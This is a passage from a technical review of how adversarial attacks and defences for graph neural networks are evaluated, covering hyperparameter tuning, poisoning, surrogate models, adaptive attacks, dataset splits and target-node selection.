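Selecting a model by clean accuracy can also produce one that has a perfect robustness score only because it ignores the graph. On Chameleon, where linked pages are often unlike each other, GNNGuard removed every link, so in effect it classified each page on its own. Attacks on the links therefore had no effect, and its misclassification rate was zero for all seven attacks at all budgets.

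A defender who expects attacks could instead simulate one on the validation nodes and keep the configuration that is most robust to it. This might produce a more robust victim, but the result would depend on the simulated attack. A fair test would then have to include other attacks, just as a test of accuracy has to use nodes that were not used for selection.

### Validation labels as training data

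Tuning gives the model information from the validation labels, and a model with more hyperparameters can use more of it. Li, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Setting of Semi-supervised Learning on Graphs*, call this "over-tuning". They studied accuracy without attacks on the standard splits of Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed. These have 500 validation nodes and at most 140 training nodes, so most of the known labels are in the validation set. A single hyperparameter can change accuracy a lot. Raising the dropout rate from 0.6 to 0.75 lowered the accuracy of GCNII, a deeper version of the GCN, from 85.5% to 79.0% on Cora.

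To measure how much the labels help, Li and colleagues tuned five GNNs on Cora by grid search while hiding all but some of the validation labels. Going from 100 visible validation labels to 500 raised test accuracy by one to three points. They then pushed the idea to its limit with a procedure called ValidUtil, which they intended as a reduction to absurdity and not as a useful method:

1. Train a GNN as usual and predict a label for each validation node.
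2. Treat these 500 predicted labels as 500 extra hyperparameters, and add the nodes to the training set with them.
3. Take one validation node and train a model with each possible class as its label.
4. Keep the class that gives the highest accuracy on the validation set, then go on to the next node.
5. After the last node, train the final model with all the chosen labels.

A flexible enough network will memorise whatever label it receives for a node, so it classifies that node correctly exactly when the label is correct. Each correct classification raises validation accuracy by 1/500, or 0.2 percentage points. Step 4 therefore recovers the true label in most cases. The final model trains on nearly all 640 known labels instead of 140, even though the procedure uses validation labels only to compute validation scores.

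With ValidUtil, an ordinary GCN reached 85.8% on Cora, against the usual 81.5%. This was slightly better than GCNII, which Li and colleagues list as the best model on Cora at the time. PPNP, a model that spreads predictions across the graph in the manner of PageRank, reached 77.3% on CiteSeer with ValidUtil, against 75.4% for the best published model. Accuracy improved on test nodes, whose labels ValidUtil did not use. But it is unfair to credit the architecture with an improvement that came from extra labels.

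The threat to an ordinary grid search is much smaller. A choice among $N$ configurations can carry at most $\log_2 N$ bits of information about the validation labels. That is about 11 bits for the GCN's 2,187 configurations and 2.6 bits for GCN-Jaccard's six. The labels that ValidUtil chooses on Cora can carry up to $500\log_2 7\approx1{,}404$ bits. So the unequal grids in the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues can't leak many labels. The gain of one to three points in the experiment with ordinary settings probably occurs because 500 labels identify a good configuration more reliably than 100 do.

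Li and colleagues propose abolishing the fixed validation set and giving each model one set of labelled nodes, which its designers can divide as they see fit. They recommend using half of the labels to choose the hyperparameters and then training the final model on all of them. A model with many hyperparameters then gets no extra labels for its search, since every competitor can train on the same ones. Ngo and colleagues stay closer to convention. They use training and validation sets of equal size, which removes the worst imbalance, but the final victim still trains on only half of the labelled nodes. An operator who wanted the best model would probably train on the other half too, so even the tuned victim differs slightly from the model an attacker would face.

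### Tuning after the data has been poisoned

In an evasion attack, the defender can choose hyperparameters on clean data because training ends before the attack begins. This is harder to justify for poisoning, where the victim trains on an altered graph and the experimenter has to explain how the defender could have chosen hyperparameters on an unaltered one.

The same problem arises when an attacker corrupts labels and leaves the graph alone. Lingam, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Rethinking Label Poisoning for GNNs*, examined earlier studies of such attacks and identified six faults:

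- The validation set was much larger than the training set.
- The studies didn't report standard deviations across splits.
- They attacked only undefended models.
- Their training and validation sets contained equally many nodes of each class, unlike the graph as a whole.
- They used default hyperparameters.
- They left the validation labels clean.

Some corrections to these faults make the attacks weaker, and others make them stronger. In tests on Cora-ML with 5% to 30% of the training labels flipped, splits that followed the real class proportions weakened the attacks, by up to 17% for those that optimise their choice of labels. Tuning the victim over only 20 configurations weakened them further. After tuning, an attack called MG, which earlier work had presented as the strongest, did no more harm than random flips when it changed 5% or 15% of the labels. Poisoning the validation labels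 as well made every attack stronger. For LFK, an attack that chooses its flips using a simplified GCN, the combined corrections favoured the defender by about 9% on average over four models. Class proportions contributed most, followed by tuning.

These tuned victims were more robust than untuned ones, whereas Ngo and colleagues mostly found the opposite on Cora and CiteSeer. The two results are compatible because the experimenters tuned at different times. Lingam and colleagues let the defender tune on the poisoned data and so adapt to it. If false labels made it harmful to fit the training set closely, for example, the search could choose more weight decay. In Ngo and colleagues' benchmark, the victim retrains on the poisoned graph with settings chosen for the clean one, so, like an untuned victim, it can't adapt its settings to the attack. The attacks also differ, so timing may not be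 the whole reason.

Lingam and colleagues argue against clean validation labels because a defender who knew they were clean could train on them and ignore the suspect ones. They propose letting the attacker poison the whole labelled set, which the defender then divides into training and validation nodes. Li and colleagues proposed a similar approach for quite different reasons.

Much of the argument also applies to links. A defender who still had the clean graph could train on it, or compare it with the new one and inspect every link that had changed. Choosing settings on clean data makes sense mainly for an operator who configured a model some time ago, has regularly retrained it with the same settings as the graph grew, and failed to keep or check the old version of the graph. A company could plausibly be in this position, which matches the benchmark's algorithm exactly, but a defender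 who builds a first model from a graph that an attacker has already altered is not.

For a targeted attack with a small budget, retuning the victim may make little difference. One false link changes the predictions of only a few validation nodes, so a new search would score most configurations almost as before, though it could still pick a different one if several were nearly tied. Retuning would also take a great deal of compute, because every target has its own altered graph. For the GCN, 750 altered graphs and 2,187 configurations require 1.64 million training runs for each attack and budget on each dataset.

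Tuning after poisoning matters more for a global attack and takes less compute. The attack alters links all over the graph, so the best settings can change, and it produces only one altered graph per split. Repeating the full search on five splits would take 10,935 runs for each attack and budget. Trying only the 20 configurations that were enough to weaken the label attacks would take 100 runs.

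## The attacker's settings and the strength of the test

Retuning on a poisoned graph lets the defender adapt to the attack. An attacker can also adapt to the victim, and how well this works depends on the attack's settings. These include the surrogate's architecture and training, the loss, the number of optimisation steps, the links the attack may consider and the computing time. Two attacks with the same victim, targets and budget can still differ in all of these.

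Attacks with the same name can be implemented differently, which can affect their results. Ngo and colleagues' FGA took 0.36 seconds for 50 targets on Cora with a budget of one link and 1.57 seconds with a budget of five, which suggests that it recomputes the gradient after every change. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, instead compute FGA's gradient once and flip all the highest-ranked links together. Their version of PGD draws 100 candidate graphs at the end and keeps the most damaging one. They also found that the Adam optimiser can weaken Metattack.

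### Matching the surrogate to the victim

In the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, each attack uses the same type of surrogate model against every victim, because an attacker may not know the victim's architecture. SGA uses SGC, a simplified GCN, and the other five published attacks use a GCN. The type matters because models weight neighbours differently, so the most harmful link for one may not be the most harmful for another.

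Suppose a target has four links and an attacker can add a false fifth to one of two papers. One is an obscure paper with a single link, whose words would lower the target's margin by 1 at full weight. The other is a hub with 99 links, whose words would lower it by 3 at full weight. One GCN layer gives the obscure paper a weight of $1/\sqrt{6\cdot3}\approx0.24$ and the hub a weight of $1/\sqrt{6\cdot101}\approx0.04$. A layer that averages gives each of them a weight of 1/6.

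| False link to | Damage in a GCN layer | Damage in an averaging layer |
|---|---|---|
| the obscure paper | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| the hub | 0.12 | 0.50 |

An attacker with a GCN surrogate would pick the obscure paper, which is the better choice against a GCN. But the hub would do three times as much damage to a victim model that uses averaging.

The evasion results on Cora with a budget of two links show how much the victim can matter. The table gives misclassification rates for three published attacks and for L1D-RND, the baseline that uses no surrogate.

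| Victim | PR-BCD | Nettack | FGA | L1D-RND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 53.9% | 49.6% | 46.1% | 22.5% |
| GIN | 40.5% | 45.2% | 31.1% | 37.1% |
| GraphSAGE | 35.5% | 41.9% | 31.1% | 34.0% |
| PNA | 43.1% | 49.9% | 40.4% | 41.6% |

PR-BCD beats Nettack on the GCN but does worse than Nettack by about five to seven points on the other victim models. With larger budgets it also does worse than FGA. With five links, for example, PR-BCD reached 52.1% on PNA and FGA reached 62.8%.

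Ngo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the difference between PR-BCD's surrogate and these victims, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Nettack and FGA also use GCN surrogates. The rate in the table drops between the GCN and GIN by 13 points for PR-BCD and 15 for FGA, but by only four for Nettack. FGA does much less optimisation than PR-BCD and drops slightly more, which is evidence against blaming PR-BCD's drop on optimising too closely against its surrogate. PR-BCD also did poorly against a GCN on PubMed, trailing Nettack by 19 points with two links.

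At least part of the published attacks' drop on GIN probably comes from poor transfer rather than from GIN being harder to attack, because L1D-RND did almost 15 points more damage to GIN than to the GCN. The size of this effect is uncertain, since the baseline's rate on GIN had a standard deviation of 15 points and the targets differ between victims. A mismatch between surrogate and victim doesn't always weaken an attack. On OGB-arXiv with five links, SGA made GraphSAGE misclassify 71.3% of targets and the GCN 58.7%, even though its surrogate is much closer to a GCN, but that result comes from only one split.

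Still, a comparison that uses only a GCN as the victim favours attacks that use a GCN surrogate. In the two-link test on Cora, L1D-RND trails the weakest published attack by 22 points on the GCN, but it beats three of the six on GIN and three on GraphSAGE. An attack with a GraphSAGE surrogate could be at a similar disadvantage in a GCN-only test, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that its search method was poor. Testing each attack with several surrogates against several victims would separate the quality of the search from how well the surrogate matches the victim.

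### What a cheap baseline tests

L1D-RND chooses at random whether to add or remove a link. To add one, it randomly samples nodes not yet linked to the target and links the target to the one with the most links. To remove one, it randomly samples the target's original neighbours, scores each by the total size of its own features and its neighbours' features, and cuts the link to the one with the highest score.

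The two rules help. Ngo and colleagues report that L1D-RND beat a completely random attack in 84% of settings, by 5.2 points on average. On GRAND, it did better in every setting, by an average of 13.4 points.

Against an undefended GCN, L1D-RND came last of the seven attacks at every budget on all three citation graphs. This may be partly because a GCN gives little weight to a link from a hub, as in the example above. But on all three graphs, the baseline did more evasion damage to PNA with a single link than any published attack did. It was also the best attack on GRAND in 26 of 30 combinations of dataset, budget and type of test. It came second on GARNET, second behind Nettack on GCORN and RUNG, and last on GCN-Jaccard.

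Ngo and colleagues suggest that many defences are built for optimised attacks and so cope badly with simple, varied changes. Findings by Mujkanovic and colleagues suggest a more specific explanation, that the baseline's two simple rules may happen to exploit weaknesses that a GCN surrogate doesn't have. When they designed attacks specifically for GRAND, they found that deleting links was unusually effective, and L1D-RND deletes a link in about half of its steps. Attacks computed on a GCN tend instead to add links between dissimilar nodes. Mujkanovic and colleagues also found that links to hubs worked well against GNN-SVD, which keeps only the dominant structure of the graph, and GARNET starts from a similar idea.

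The comparison with L1D-RND mainly tests the other attacks. If Nettack does less damage to GRAND than a baseline that uses no model, Nettack's low misclassification rate is poor evidence that GRAND is robust. A researcher who tested GRAND with Nettack alone could not notice this. Beating the baseline is weak evidence that an attack is a strong test, because it shows only that the attack gets something useful from its surrogate, and a much stronger attack may still exist.

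### Computing time

Attacks also differ greatly in the time they need. Ngo and colleagues measured the following totals for 50 targets, in seconds:

| Attack | Cora, one link | Cora, five links | PubMed, one link | PubMed, five links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1D-RND | 0.17 | 0.92 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| FGA | 0.36 | 1.6 | 14 | 59 |
| GOttack | 8.1 | 21 | 154 | 554 |
| SGA | 17 | 19 | 18 | 20 |
| Nettack | 20 | 63 | 424 | 1,754 |
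| PGD | 111 | 95 | 4,115 | 3,689 |
| PR-BCD | 159 | 163 | 174 | 173 |

PR-BCD is the slowest attack on Cora, but it takes hardly any longer on PubMed. With a budget of five links on PubMed, it is about ten times as fast as Nettack. Nettack and GOttack take longer as the budget grows because they search again for every link. The budget has little effect on the running times of PGD and PR-BCD, which optimise all the changes together.

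More computation doesn't guarantee a stronger test. With five links on PubMed, PGD took 62 times as long as FGA but made the GCN misclassify 44.9% of the targets in the evasion test, compared with 58.0% for FGA. If both attacks had the same time limit, FGA could run dozens of times with different surrogates and keep the best result for each target. That experiment would measure what an attacker can do with a given amount of computation, whereas the benchmark measures what each attack does in a single run.

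Some attacks need too much memory to test on large graphs. FGA and PGD store an entry for every possible link, which takes more than 100 gigabytes on OGB-arXiv. A comparison on large graphs therefore includes only attacks that avoid this, even if the others would do more damage.

### Attacks designed for a particular defence

If the surrogate lacks the victim's defence, the attacker may choose links that the defence will remove. Suppose the defence deletes links between papers with too few words in common, as GCN-Jaccard does. In the earlier averaging example, two false neighbours contributing −3 each were enough to flip a node with four original inputs of +1. If the defence deletes links to such dissimilar neighbours, an attack that ignores the defence fails at any budget, which makes the defence look unbeatable. An attacker who knows the rule would choose neighbours just similar enough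 to pass, each contributing −2, and three of these flip the prediction. The defence therefore raises the number of links the attacker needs from two to three.

Mujkanovic and colleagues tested how often this happens in practice. They sorted 49 published defences by how they work and selected seven before running any experiments, usually the most cited one of each kind with public code. Their selection was GCN-Jaccard, GNN-SVD, GRAND, GNNGuard, RobustGCN, the Soft Median defence and ProGNN, which learns a cleaned-up graph while training the model. They left out defences that use adversarial training. For each of the seven they built adaptive attacks, meaning attacks optimised against that defence by someone who knows the model, its weights and the data. Their general method was:

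1. Work out how the defence stops harmful links.
2. Try simple attacks first, such as changes computed on a similar model or a search that tries every possible single change.
3. Run a gradient-based attack on the defended model itself.
4. If part of the defence blocks or distorts the gradients, replace that part with a smoother substitute during the search, or leave it out.
5. Adjust the loss, then tune the attack's learning rate, optimiser and number of steps.
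6. Test the resulting graph on the complete, unmodified defence.

GNN-SVD needed a substitute of this kind. It replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation, which removes many of an attacker's changes, and the gradients through that approximation are unstable. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore replaced the approximation of the altered graph, $L(A+\delta A)$, with

$$L(A)+\delta A\circ W(A),$$

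where $\delta A$ holds the changes and $W(A)$ weights each change by how well it fits the graph's main structure. The symbol $\circ$ means multiplication entry by entry. The search could then favour changes that would survive the approximation. The first working version took about three days, compared with half an hour for GCN-Jaccard.

ProGNN was difficult to attack because changes computed on one trained copy worked only if the victim model started from the same random seed. Optimising the changes against several copies trained with different seeds solved this.

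Mujkanovic and colleagues summarised robustness across budgets by the area under the curve of accuracy against budget. For global attacks, they counted only the area above the accuracy of a network that ignores the links. This area was on average 40% smaller under adaptive attacks than under fixed attacks computed on an ordinary GCN, which is not the same as a fall of 40 percentage points in accuracy. The reduction was statistically significant in 85% of cases.

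Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN, and most of the others were hardly better. GNN-SVD's accuracy on Cora-ML fell to 24% after the attack poisoned 2.5% of the links. In an evasion test with a budget of 5%, it fell to 9%, below the 14% or so expected from random guessing among seven classes. GRAND and the Soft Median defence kept some of their advantage in some settings, but less than their original evaluations had reported.

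Bad hyperparameters probably don't explain these failures. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that the original settings often gave poor robustness, so they tuned each defence to resist the adaptive attacks better without losing clean accuracy. They tuned the undefended GCN in the same way. Their fixed global attacks were also probably stronger than usual, because at each budget they used whichever of several attacks did the most damage to a GCN.

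### What an identical attack controls

Running one identical attack against every defence seems fair because the attack can't favour any defence through a change in its settings. To see what this leaves out, let $R(m)$ be the lowest accuracy that any permitted change to the graph could cause for model $m$. Attack $a$ usually finds a less harmful change, so the accuracy an experimenter measures is

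$$A(a,m)=R(m)+g(a,m),\qquad g(a,m)\ge0,$$

where $g$ is the damage the attack failed to find. For two models,

$$A(a,m_1)-A(a,m_2)=\big[R(m_1)-R(m_2)\big]+\big[g(a,m_1)-g(a,m_2)\big].$$

Using the same attack for both models fixes $a$, but $g$ also depends on the model. Suppose the strongest possible attack on each model would lower accuracy to 40% for a defended model and 45% for a GCN. An attack computed on a GCN might lower the GCN's accuracy to 50% but the defended model's only to 70%. The defence then appears to add 20 points, although the defended model's worst-case accuracy is five points below the GCN's.

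Testing each defence with the identical attack measures only how well it resists those particular changes. The result is useful to an operator who expects that attack, but it is misleading when a paper treats it as the defence's robustness to attacks in general.

Adaptive attacks reduce $g$ but make the comparison less controlled. If one defence gets three days of work and another gets half an hour, the attacks may miss different amounts of damage, and a better attack might still break a defence that survives. Mujkanovic and colleagues partly compensate for this by also testing every defence on the strongest graphs they found for the others. At each budget, they report the lowest accuracy that any attack achieved. This value is an upper bound on $R(m)$, and further attacks can lower the bound but not raise it. They argue that anyone who proposes a defence should make a reasonable effort to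 break it before claiming that it works.

### Stored graphs as a shared test

Mujkanovic and colleagues published their altered graphs so that others could test new defences without designing attacks. The collection contains about 2,700 graphs based on CiteSeer and Cora-ML, with five data splits, evasion and poisoning attacks, and budgets of up to 15% of the links. Everyone who uses it tests against the same changes, which removes differences in surrogates, losses and software versions. If a defence loses its advantage on even one of the graphs, it isn't robust in the worst case.

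Song, Li and colleagues (2026) use the collection in a later paper, *GPROMPTSHIELD*, which studies graph prompts. These are small learned changes to a graph's features that adapt a pre-trained GNN to a new task while its weights stay fixed. The paper proposes two ways to make prompts more robust. The first adds special prompts to nodes that seem vulnerable, such as those with few links or dissimilar neighbours. The second trains a network on the features alone and uses its most confident predictions as extra labels for tuning the prompt.

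They tested both on stored graphs made to attack GNN-SVD, GRAND, GNNGuard and GCN-Jaccard, with five labelled nodes per class. With one method of pre-training, the existing prompt GPPT was 20% to 32% accurate on the four kinds of Cora-ML graph. The version with special prompts for vulnerable nodes reached 46% to 55%. The version with extra labels reached 63% to 66% across both datasets.

Song and colleagues describe these as results under adaptive attacks. The attacks were adaptive for the four earlier defences but were only transferred to the new prompts, because the stored graphs were not optimised against those prompts. An attacker who knew about the special prompts could look for harmful links that keep a node's link count and similarity above the thresholds. The extra labels are harder to manipulate through links, because the network that supplies them ignores the graph. But the final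 prediction still comes from a GNN that uses the altered links, so an attack on that model could succeed.

A defence must therefore pass the shared test to support a claim of worst-case robustness, but passing isn't enough. Adaptive attacks were the most effective in 15 of the 16 cases where Mujkanovic and colleagues compared them with attacks transferred from other models. They also point out that GNN-SVD would partly pass the test if the collection left out the graphs designed for it, even though a suitable attack destroys its accuracy. A new defence is in the same position, because the collection can't contain graphs designed for it. The graphs are also public, so a designer could tune a defence until it passes, which would weaken the test further.

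### Whether the attacker knows the defence

Ngo and colleagues left attacks tailored to each defence's mechanism out of their benchmark because they wanted to model a practical situation in which neither side knows the other's model or strategy. They did run PR-BCD directly against defended models and report only marginal differences from the version with a fixed surrogate.

Mujkanovic and colleagues accept that fixed attacks matter for security, because a real attacker is unlikely to know everything about the model and the data. But an attacker who doesn't know the exact model may still know many of the possible defences, since the best-known ones are public. The attacker could prepare changes against several of them and choose links that work against most, much as L1D-RND succeeds against some defences without information about which one is in use. A defence that depends on secrecy also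 fails once someone guesses it.

The small difference between the two versions of PR-BCD doesn't settle whether the test was strong. Running a gradient attack directly on a defended model makes it adaptive, but the attack can still be weak if the defence contains a hard filter or unstable gradients. It may also mostly make the wrong kind of change. For example, Mujkanovic and colleagues found that deleting links was especially effective against GNNGuard. GNNGuard can't restore a deleted link, so an attack that mostly adds links misses this weakness.

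For targeted evasion attacks, a brute-force search can provide a stronger check without using gradients. Mujkanovic and colleagues used one that tries every possible one-link change to the target and its neighbours, keeps the most harmful and repeats until the budget runs out. PGD and Nettack rarely beat it. For a target with six neighbours on Cora-ML, the search needs nearly 20,000 predictions for each link in the budget. At a millisecond per prediction, 750 such targets with a budget of one link would take about four hours. With that budget, the search finds the most harmful change to the links of the target or its neighbours, whatever the defence does to its gradients. With larger budgets, its greedy choices may miss a more harmful combination.

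## Datasets, splits and the choice of target nodes

Even an exhaustive search finds the most harmful change for only one target node in one graph. The experimenter has to choose the node and the graph, and the dataset's name alone doesn't identify the graph being attacked.

### Several graphs called Cora

Cora has 2,708 papers, but some are in small groups with no citation links to the rest. Many experimenters therefore keep only the largest connected component, the biggest set of papers in which a chain of links joins any two. Shchur and colleagues did this for every dataset. The table compares the sizes of the full graphs, the components Shchur and colleagues used, and the graphs Ngo and colleagues describe.

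| Dataset | Full graph, papers | Component, papers | Component, links | Ngo and colleagues, papers | Ngo and colleagues, links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 2,485 | 5,069 | 2,708 | 5,069 |
| CiteSeer | 3,327 | 2,110 | 3,668 | 3,327 | 3,668 |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 19,717 | 44,324 | 19,717 | 44,325 |

PubMed is connected, so its full graph and its largest connected component are the same. For the other two datasets, the largest component leaves out 8% of Cora's papers and 37% of CiteSeer's. The missing papers tend to have few links, since a paper in a fragment of three can have at most two, and such papers are the easiest to attack. A random sample of targets from the full CiteSeer graph will therefore probably make an attack look stronger than a sample from the largest component.

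For Cora and CiteSeer, Ngo and colleagues give the number of nodes in the full graph but the number of links in its largest component, so one of the two figures must be wrong. They cite the Planetoid version of the datasets, which is the full graph. But they also reuse code from DeepRobust, and according to the library's *Graph Dataset* page, its two settings with a 10/10/80% split both load the largest component. For CiteSeer, training on 10% of the nodes means 333 nodes in the full graph but only 211 in the largest component.

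DeepRobust's remaining setting, "gcn", loads the full graph with 20 training nodes per class, 500 validation nodes and 1,000 test nodes. A researcher who switches to this setting to test a different split therefore also changes the graph. Other libraries have different defaults. For example, the dataset loader in GRB, the software of an earlier robustness benchmark, returns the full graph unless the user asks for the largest connected component.

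Cora-ML, the graph used in many older attack experiments, is a different dataset from Cora, and DeepRobust lists it separately. It has 2,810 papers. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues report an average of 5.68 links per paper in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, compared with about 4.1 in Cora's largest connected component. An attack with a budget of one link therefore changes a smaller share of a typical neighbourhood in Cora-ML than in Cora.

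An attack budget set as a percentage of all links depends on the graph and on how the experimenter counts links. Gosch and colleagues equate 5% of Cora-ML's links with 798 changes. But the graph has 2,810 papers with an average of 5.68 links each. Since each link joins two papers, that makes about 7,980 links, and 5% of those is 399. The figure of 798 seems to count each link twice, once for each of its two entries in the adjacency matrix. An experimenter who changed 798 links would therefore use double the intended budget.

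### Training and validation nodes

The next table compares the standard split with a 10/10/80% split of the largest component.

| Dataset | Standard, training | Standard, validation | 10/10/80%, training | 10/10/80%, validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 140 | 500 | 248 | 248 |
| CiteSeer | 120 | 500 | 211 | 211 |
| PubMed | 60 | 500 | 1,972 | 1,972 |

Under the standard split, the label rate (the share of nodes in the training set) is 5.2% for Cora, 3.6% for CiteSeer and 0.3% for PubMed. Under the other split, it is 10% for all three.

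The label rate affects how much a poisoned link can disturb training. In the earlier example of a graph with four links per node, one false link changed a two-layer GCN's predictions for about 34 nodes. The training loss changes only if at least one of those nodes is in the training set. The chance of that is about 97% when the training set contains 10% of nodes. Under the standard split, it is 84% for Cora but only 10% for PubMed.

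For PubMed under the standard split, nine out of ten single false links would have no effect on the training loss. In those cases, a victim retrained from the same initial weights for the same number of epochs would end up with the same weights, and the poisoning test would give the same result as the evasion test. The link could still change when training stops, because it has a 58% chance of affecting at least one of the 500 validation nodes. A large gap between poisoning and evasion on one split may therefore shrink on another, even with the same attack and victim.

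The number of validation nodes also determines how reliably early stopping detects progress. Suppose that between two epochs, 3% of a model's predictions change from wrong to right and 2% from right to wrong, so its true accuracy rises by one point. Validation accuracy would fail to rise about 18% of the time with 500 validation nodes, about 3% of the time with the 1,972 that PubMed has in a 10/10/80% split, and about 43% of the time with the 90 that Shchur and colleagues used for PubMed (30 per class). They monitored the loss instead, which avoids part of the problem, but a loss averaged over 90 nodes is also noisy.

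With few labels, the trained model also depends more on which nodes are labeled. Over Shchur and colleagues' 100 random splits, the GCN's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.9 points on PubMed, with its 60 training nodes, and 1.3 on Cora. An experimenter who attacks a model trained on only one such split can't tell how much of its robustness is due to that particular split.

### Which nodes to attack

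In the Nettack experiments, Zügner and colleagues attacked 40 correctly classified nodes: the 10 with the highest classification margins, the 10 with the lowest, and 20 chosen at random. According to Ngo and colleagues, the GOttack and PR-BCD evaluations used much the same scheme, the SGA evaluation used random targets, and the FGA evaluation used targets chosen randomly based on their labels.

Ngo and colleagues object that these schemes can miss nodes with many links. They instead chose five groups of 10 nodes: those with the highest margins, the lowest margins, the highest degrees (numbers of links) and the lowest degrees, plus a random group. After poisoning, the misclassification rate in the high-degree group was only 5% to 28%, depending on the attack, even though the victim models had no defence.

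They also report rates by exact degree for evasion attacks, averaged over Nettack, FGA and PR-BCD and over the four undefended models. This table gives a selection.

| Links | Cora | CiteSeer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 84% |
| 4 | 65% | 60% |
| 7 | 50% | 31% |
| 10 | 31% | 35% |
| 12 | 47% | 19% |
| 14 | 6% | 0% |

The rise at 12 links on Cora is probably noise, because the standard deviation there is 41 points. The overall decline is steep, which is consistent with the earlier calculation about averaging.

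The decline also depends on the budget. Ngo and colleagues give every target the same budget of one to five links, whereas Zügner and colleagues allowed as many changes as the target had links, plus two. In the earlier example of a model that averages once, a node with three neighbours flipped after two false links and a node with 20 neighbours flipped after eight. A fixed budget of five flips only the node with three neighbours. Under the older rule, the budgets would be 5 and 22, and both nodes would flip.

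Leaving out well-connected nodes therefore inflated Nettack's results less in its original tests than in later tests that choose targets the same way but fix the budget. Neither a fixed budget nor one that grows with a node's number of links suits every attacker. A spammer who pays for each false link has something like a fixed budget. If the risk is that someone notices an account whose links have changed too much, the limit is closer to a proportion of the account's links, and well-connected accounts are less safe than the rates of 5% to 28% suggest.

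The low-margin group has the opposite problem, because it contains nodes that almost any disturbance will flip. On Cora's largest connected component, with a 10/10/80% split, a GCN classifies roughly 1,700 test nodes correctly. If their margins were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the ten lowest would average about 0.003. On PubMed, which has about eight times as many test nodes, the ten lowest would average about 0.0004.

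In a poisoning test, perhaps half of such nodes would flip because the victim model is retrained from different random weights. They make up a fifth of the targets in the scheme of Ngo and colleagues, so they could add ten percentage points to any attack's misclassification rate. The baseline L1D-RND had a poisoning rate of only 9.7% against a GCN on PubMed with one link, so a weak attack's whole score could come from nodes that would have flipped without it.

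### The same attack with a different mix of targets

If $r_g$ is an attack's success rate in group $g$ and $w_g$ is that group's share of the targets, the overall misclassification rate is

$$\sum_g w_g\,r_g.$$

An experimenter can change this figure by changing the shares, even if the attack gets no better or worse at flipping any kind of node. In the invented example below, only the shares change, and each attack's success rate within each group stays the same.

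| Targets | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest margin | 20% | 20% |
| Lowest margin | 94% | 90% |
| Random | 60% | 56% |
| Highest degree | 6% | 28% |
| Lowest degree | 80% | 80% |
| Overall, 10 high-margin, 10 low-margin and 20 random | 58.5% | 55.5% |
| Overall, five groups of 10 | 52.0% | 54.8% |

Attack A drops 6.5 points when the target nodes are chosen from the five groups instead of by Nettack's scheme, while attack B drops less than one. A leads by three points under Nettack's scheme but trails by almost three with the five groups, because B is much better against well-connected nodes, which Nettack's scheme includes only by chance.

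Ngo and colleagues compared results in their benchmark with and without degree as a criterion for choosing target nodes. Including degree lowered misclassification rates by 6.9 points on Cora, 7.5 on CiteSeer and 15.0 on PubMed, an average of 9.8. One of the largest drops was 26.3 points, in the evasion rate of PR-BCD with three links against a GCN on PubMed. The ranking of the attacks changed much less, usually by less than one place on average.

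The fixed group size may partly explain the larger effect on PubMed. The ten highest-degree test nodes are about 0.5% of Cora's test set but only 0.06% of PubMed's, so they are likely to be more exceptional on PubMed.

Ngo and colleagues conclude from these results that evaluations which ignore degree systematically overstate how well attacks work. This is true relative to their own mix of targets, but there is no particular reason to treat that mix as the correct one. It gives a fifth of the weight to a few hubs, far more than their share of the graph. Only the random group, which makes up half of the targets in Nettack's scheme and a fifth in the newer one, estimates the success rate for a typical correctly classified test node. The degree groups are better for showing where an attack fails, and for that purpose the rate within each group is more useful than the overall rate.

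### Evasion tests on a graph the model has already seen

Training is usually transductive, so the victim model's training graph already includes the test papers, among them the targets, and their true links. Gosch and colleagues point out that a defender can therefore defeat every evasion attack by memorizing the original graph.

Their proof uses a deliberately trivial defence. Take any trained GNN $f$ and store the clean graph $G$ along with it. When an altered graph $G'$ arrives, the new model $\tilde f$ ignores it and classifies the stored graph:

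$$\tilde f(G')=f(G).$$

A model that memorizes its predictions for the nodes of the clean graph has the same accuracy under every attack and budget as it has on clean data. It is perfectly robust by the usual measure but useless in practice, because it also ignores genuine new links and can't classify nodes added after training.

Nobody proposes this as a real defence, but Gosch and colleagues found that published gains from adversarial training relied on something similar. Adversarial training means training a model on graphs that an attack alters anew at each step. Earlier work had combined it with self-training, in which an ordinary GNN predicts labels for all the unlabelled nodes and a new model then trains on both the known labels and these predictions. Because the predictions come from the clean graph, training on them puts information about the test nodes' true neighbours into the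 new model's weights.

To separate the effects of adversarial training and self-training, they trained a GCN on Cora with each, with both, and with neither. They then attacked each model with PGD, allowing changes to 10% of the links. Most of the gain in robustness came from self-training. Adding adversarial training helped only slightly, and adversarial training alone could make the model less robust.

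GPRGNN, which learns how much weight to give to nodes at each distance, including the node itself, came close to the trivial defence. It was trained with self-training against an adversary that could change as many links as the graph contained. Its accuracy on Cora stayed almost constant under severe attacks, while that of a GCN trained the same way fell quickly. GPRGNN had learned to ignore the links and reproduce the predicted label that went with each paper's words. This was possible because it was tested on papers it had trained on.

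An inductive test removes this shortcut. Before training, the experimenter takes the validation and test nodes, with all their links, out of the graph. After training, the experimenter restores the test nodes and their true links, and the attacker alters the resulting graph. The victim model then classifies nodes it has never seen, so a stored copy of the training graph doesn't help. Adversarial training still worked under this stricter test when Gosch and colleagues combined it with a flexible model such as GPRGNN. On Cora-ML, attacks then caused about a quarter of the accuracy loss that they caused when the same model had standard training.

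The usual 10/10/80% split doesn't work for an inductive test. A link stays in the training graph only if both of its ends do, so removing the validation and test nodes, 90% of the total, would leave about 1% of the links, or 51 of the 5,069 in Cora's largest connected component. The experimenter has to hold out fewer nodes and keep many unlabelled ones in the training graph. Holding out 10% for validation and 10% for testing would leave about 64% of the links. The victim would still train on a different graph from a transductive victim, so the two tests' results wouldn't be directly comparable, even with the same architecture and hyperparameters.

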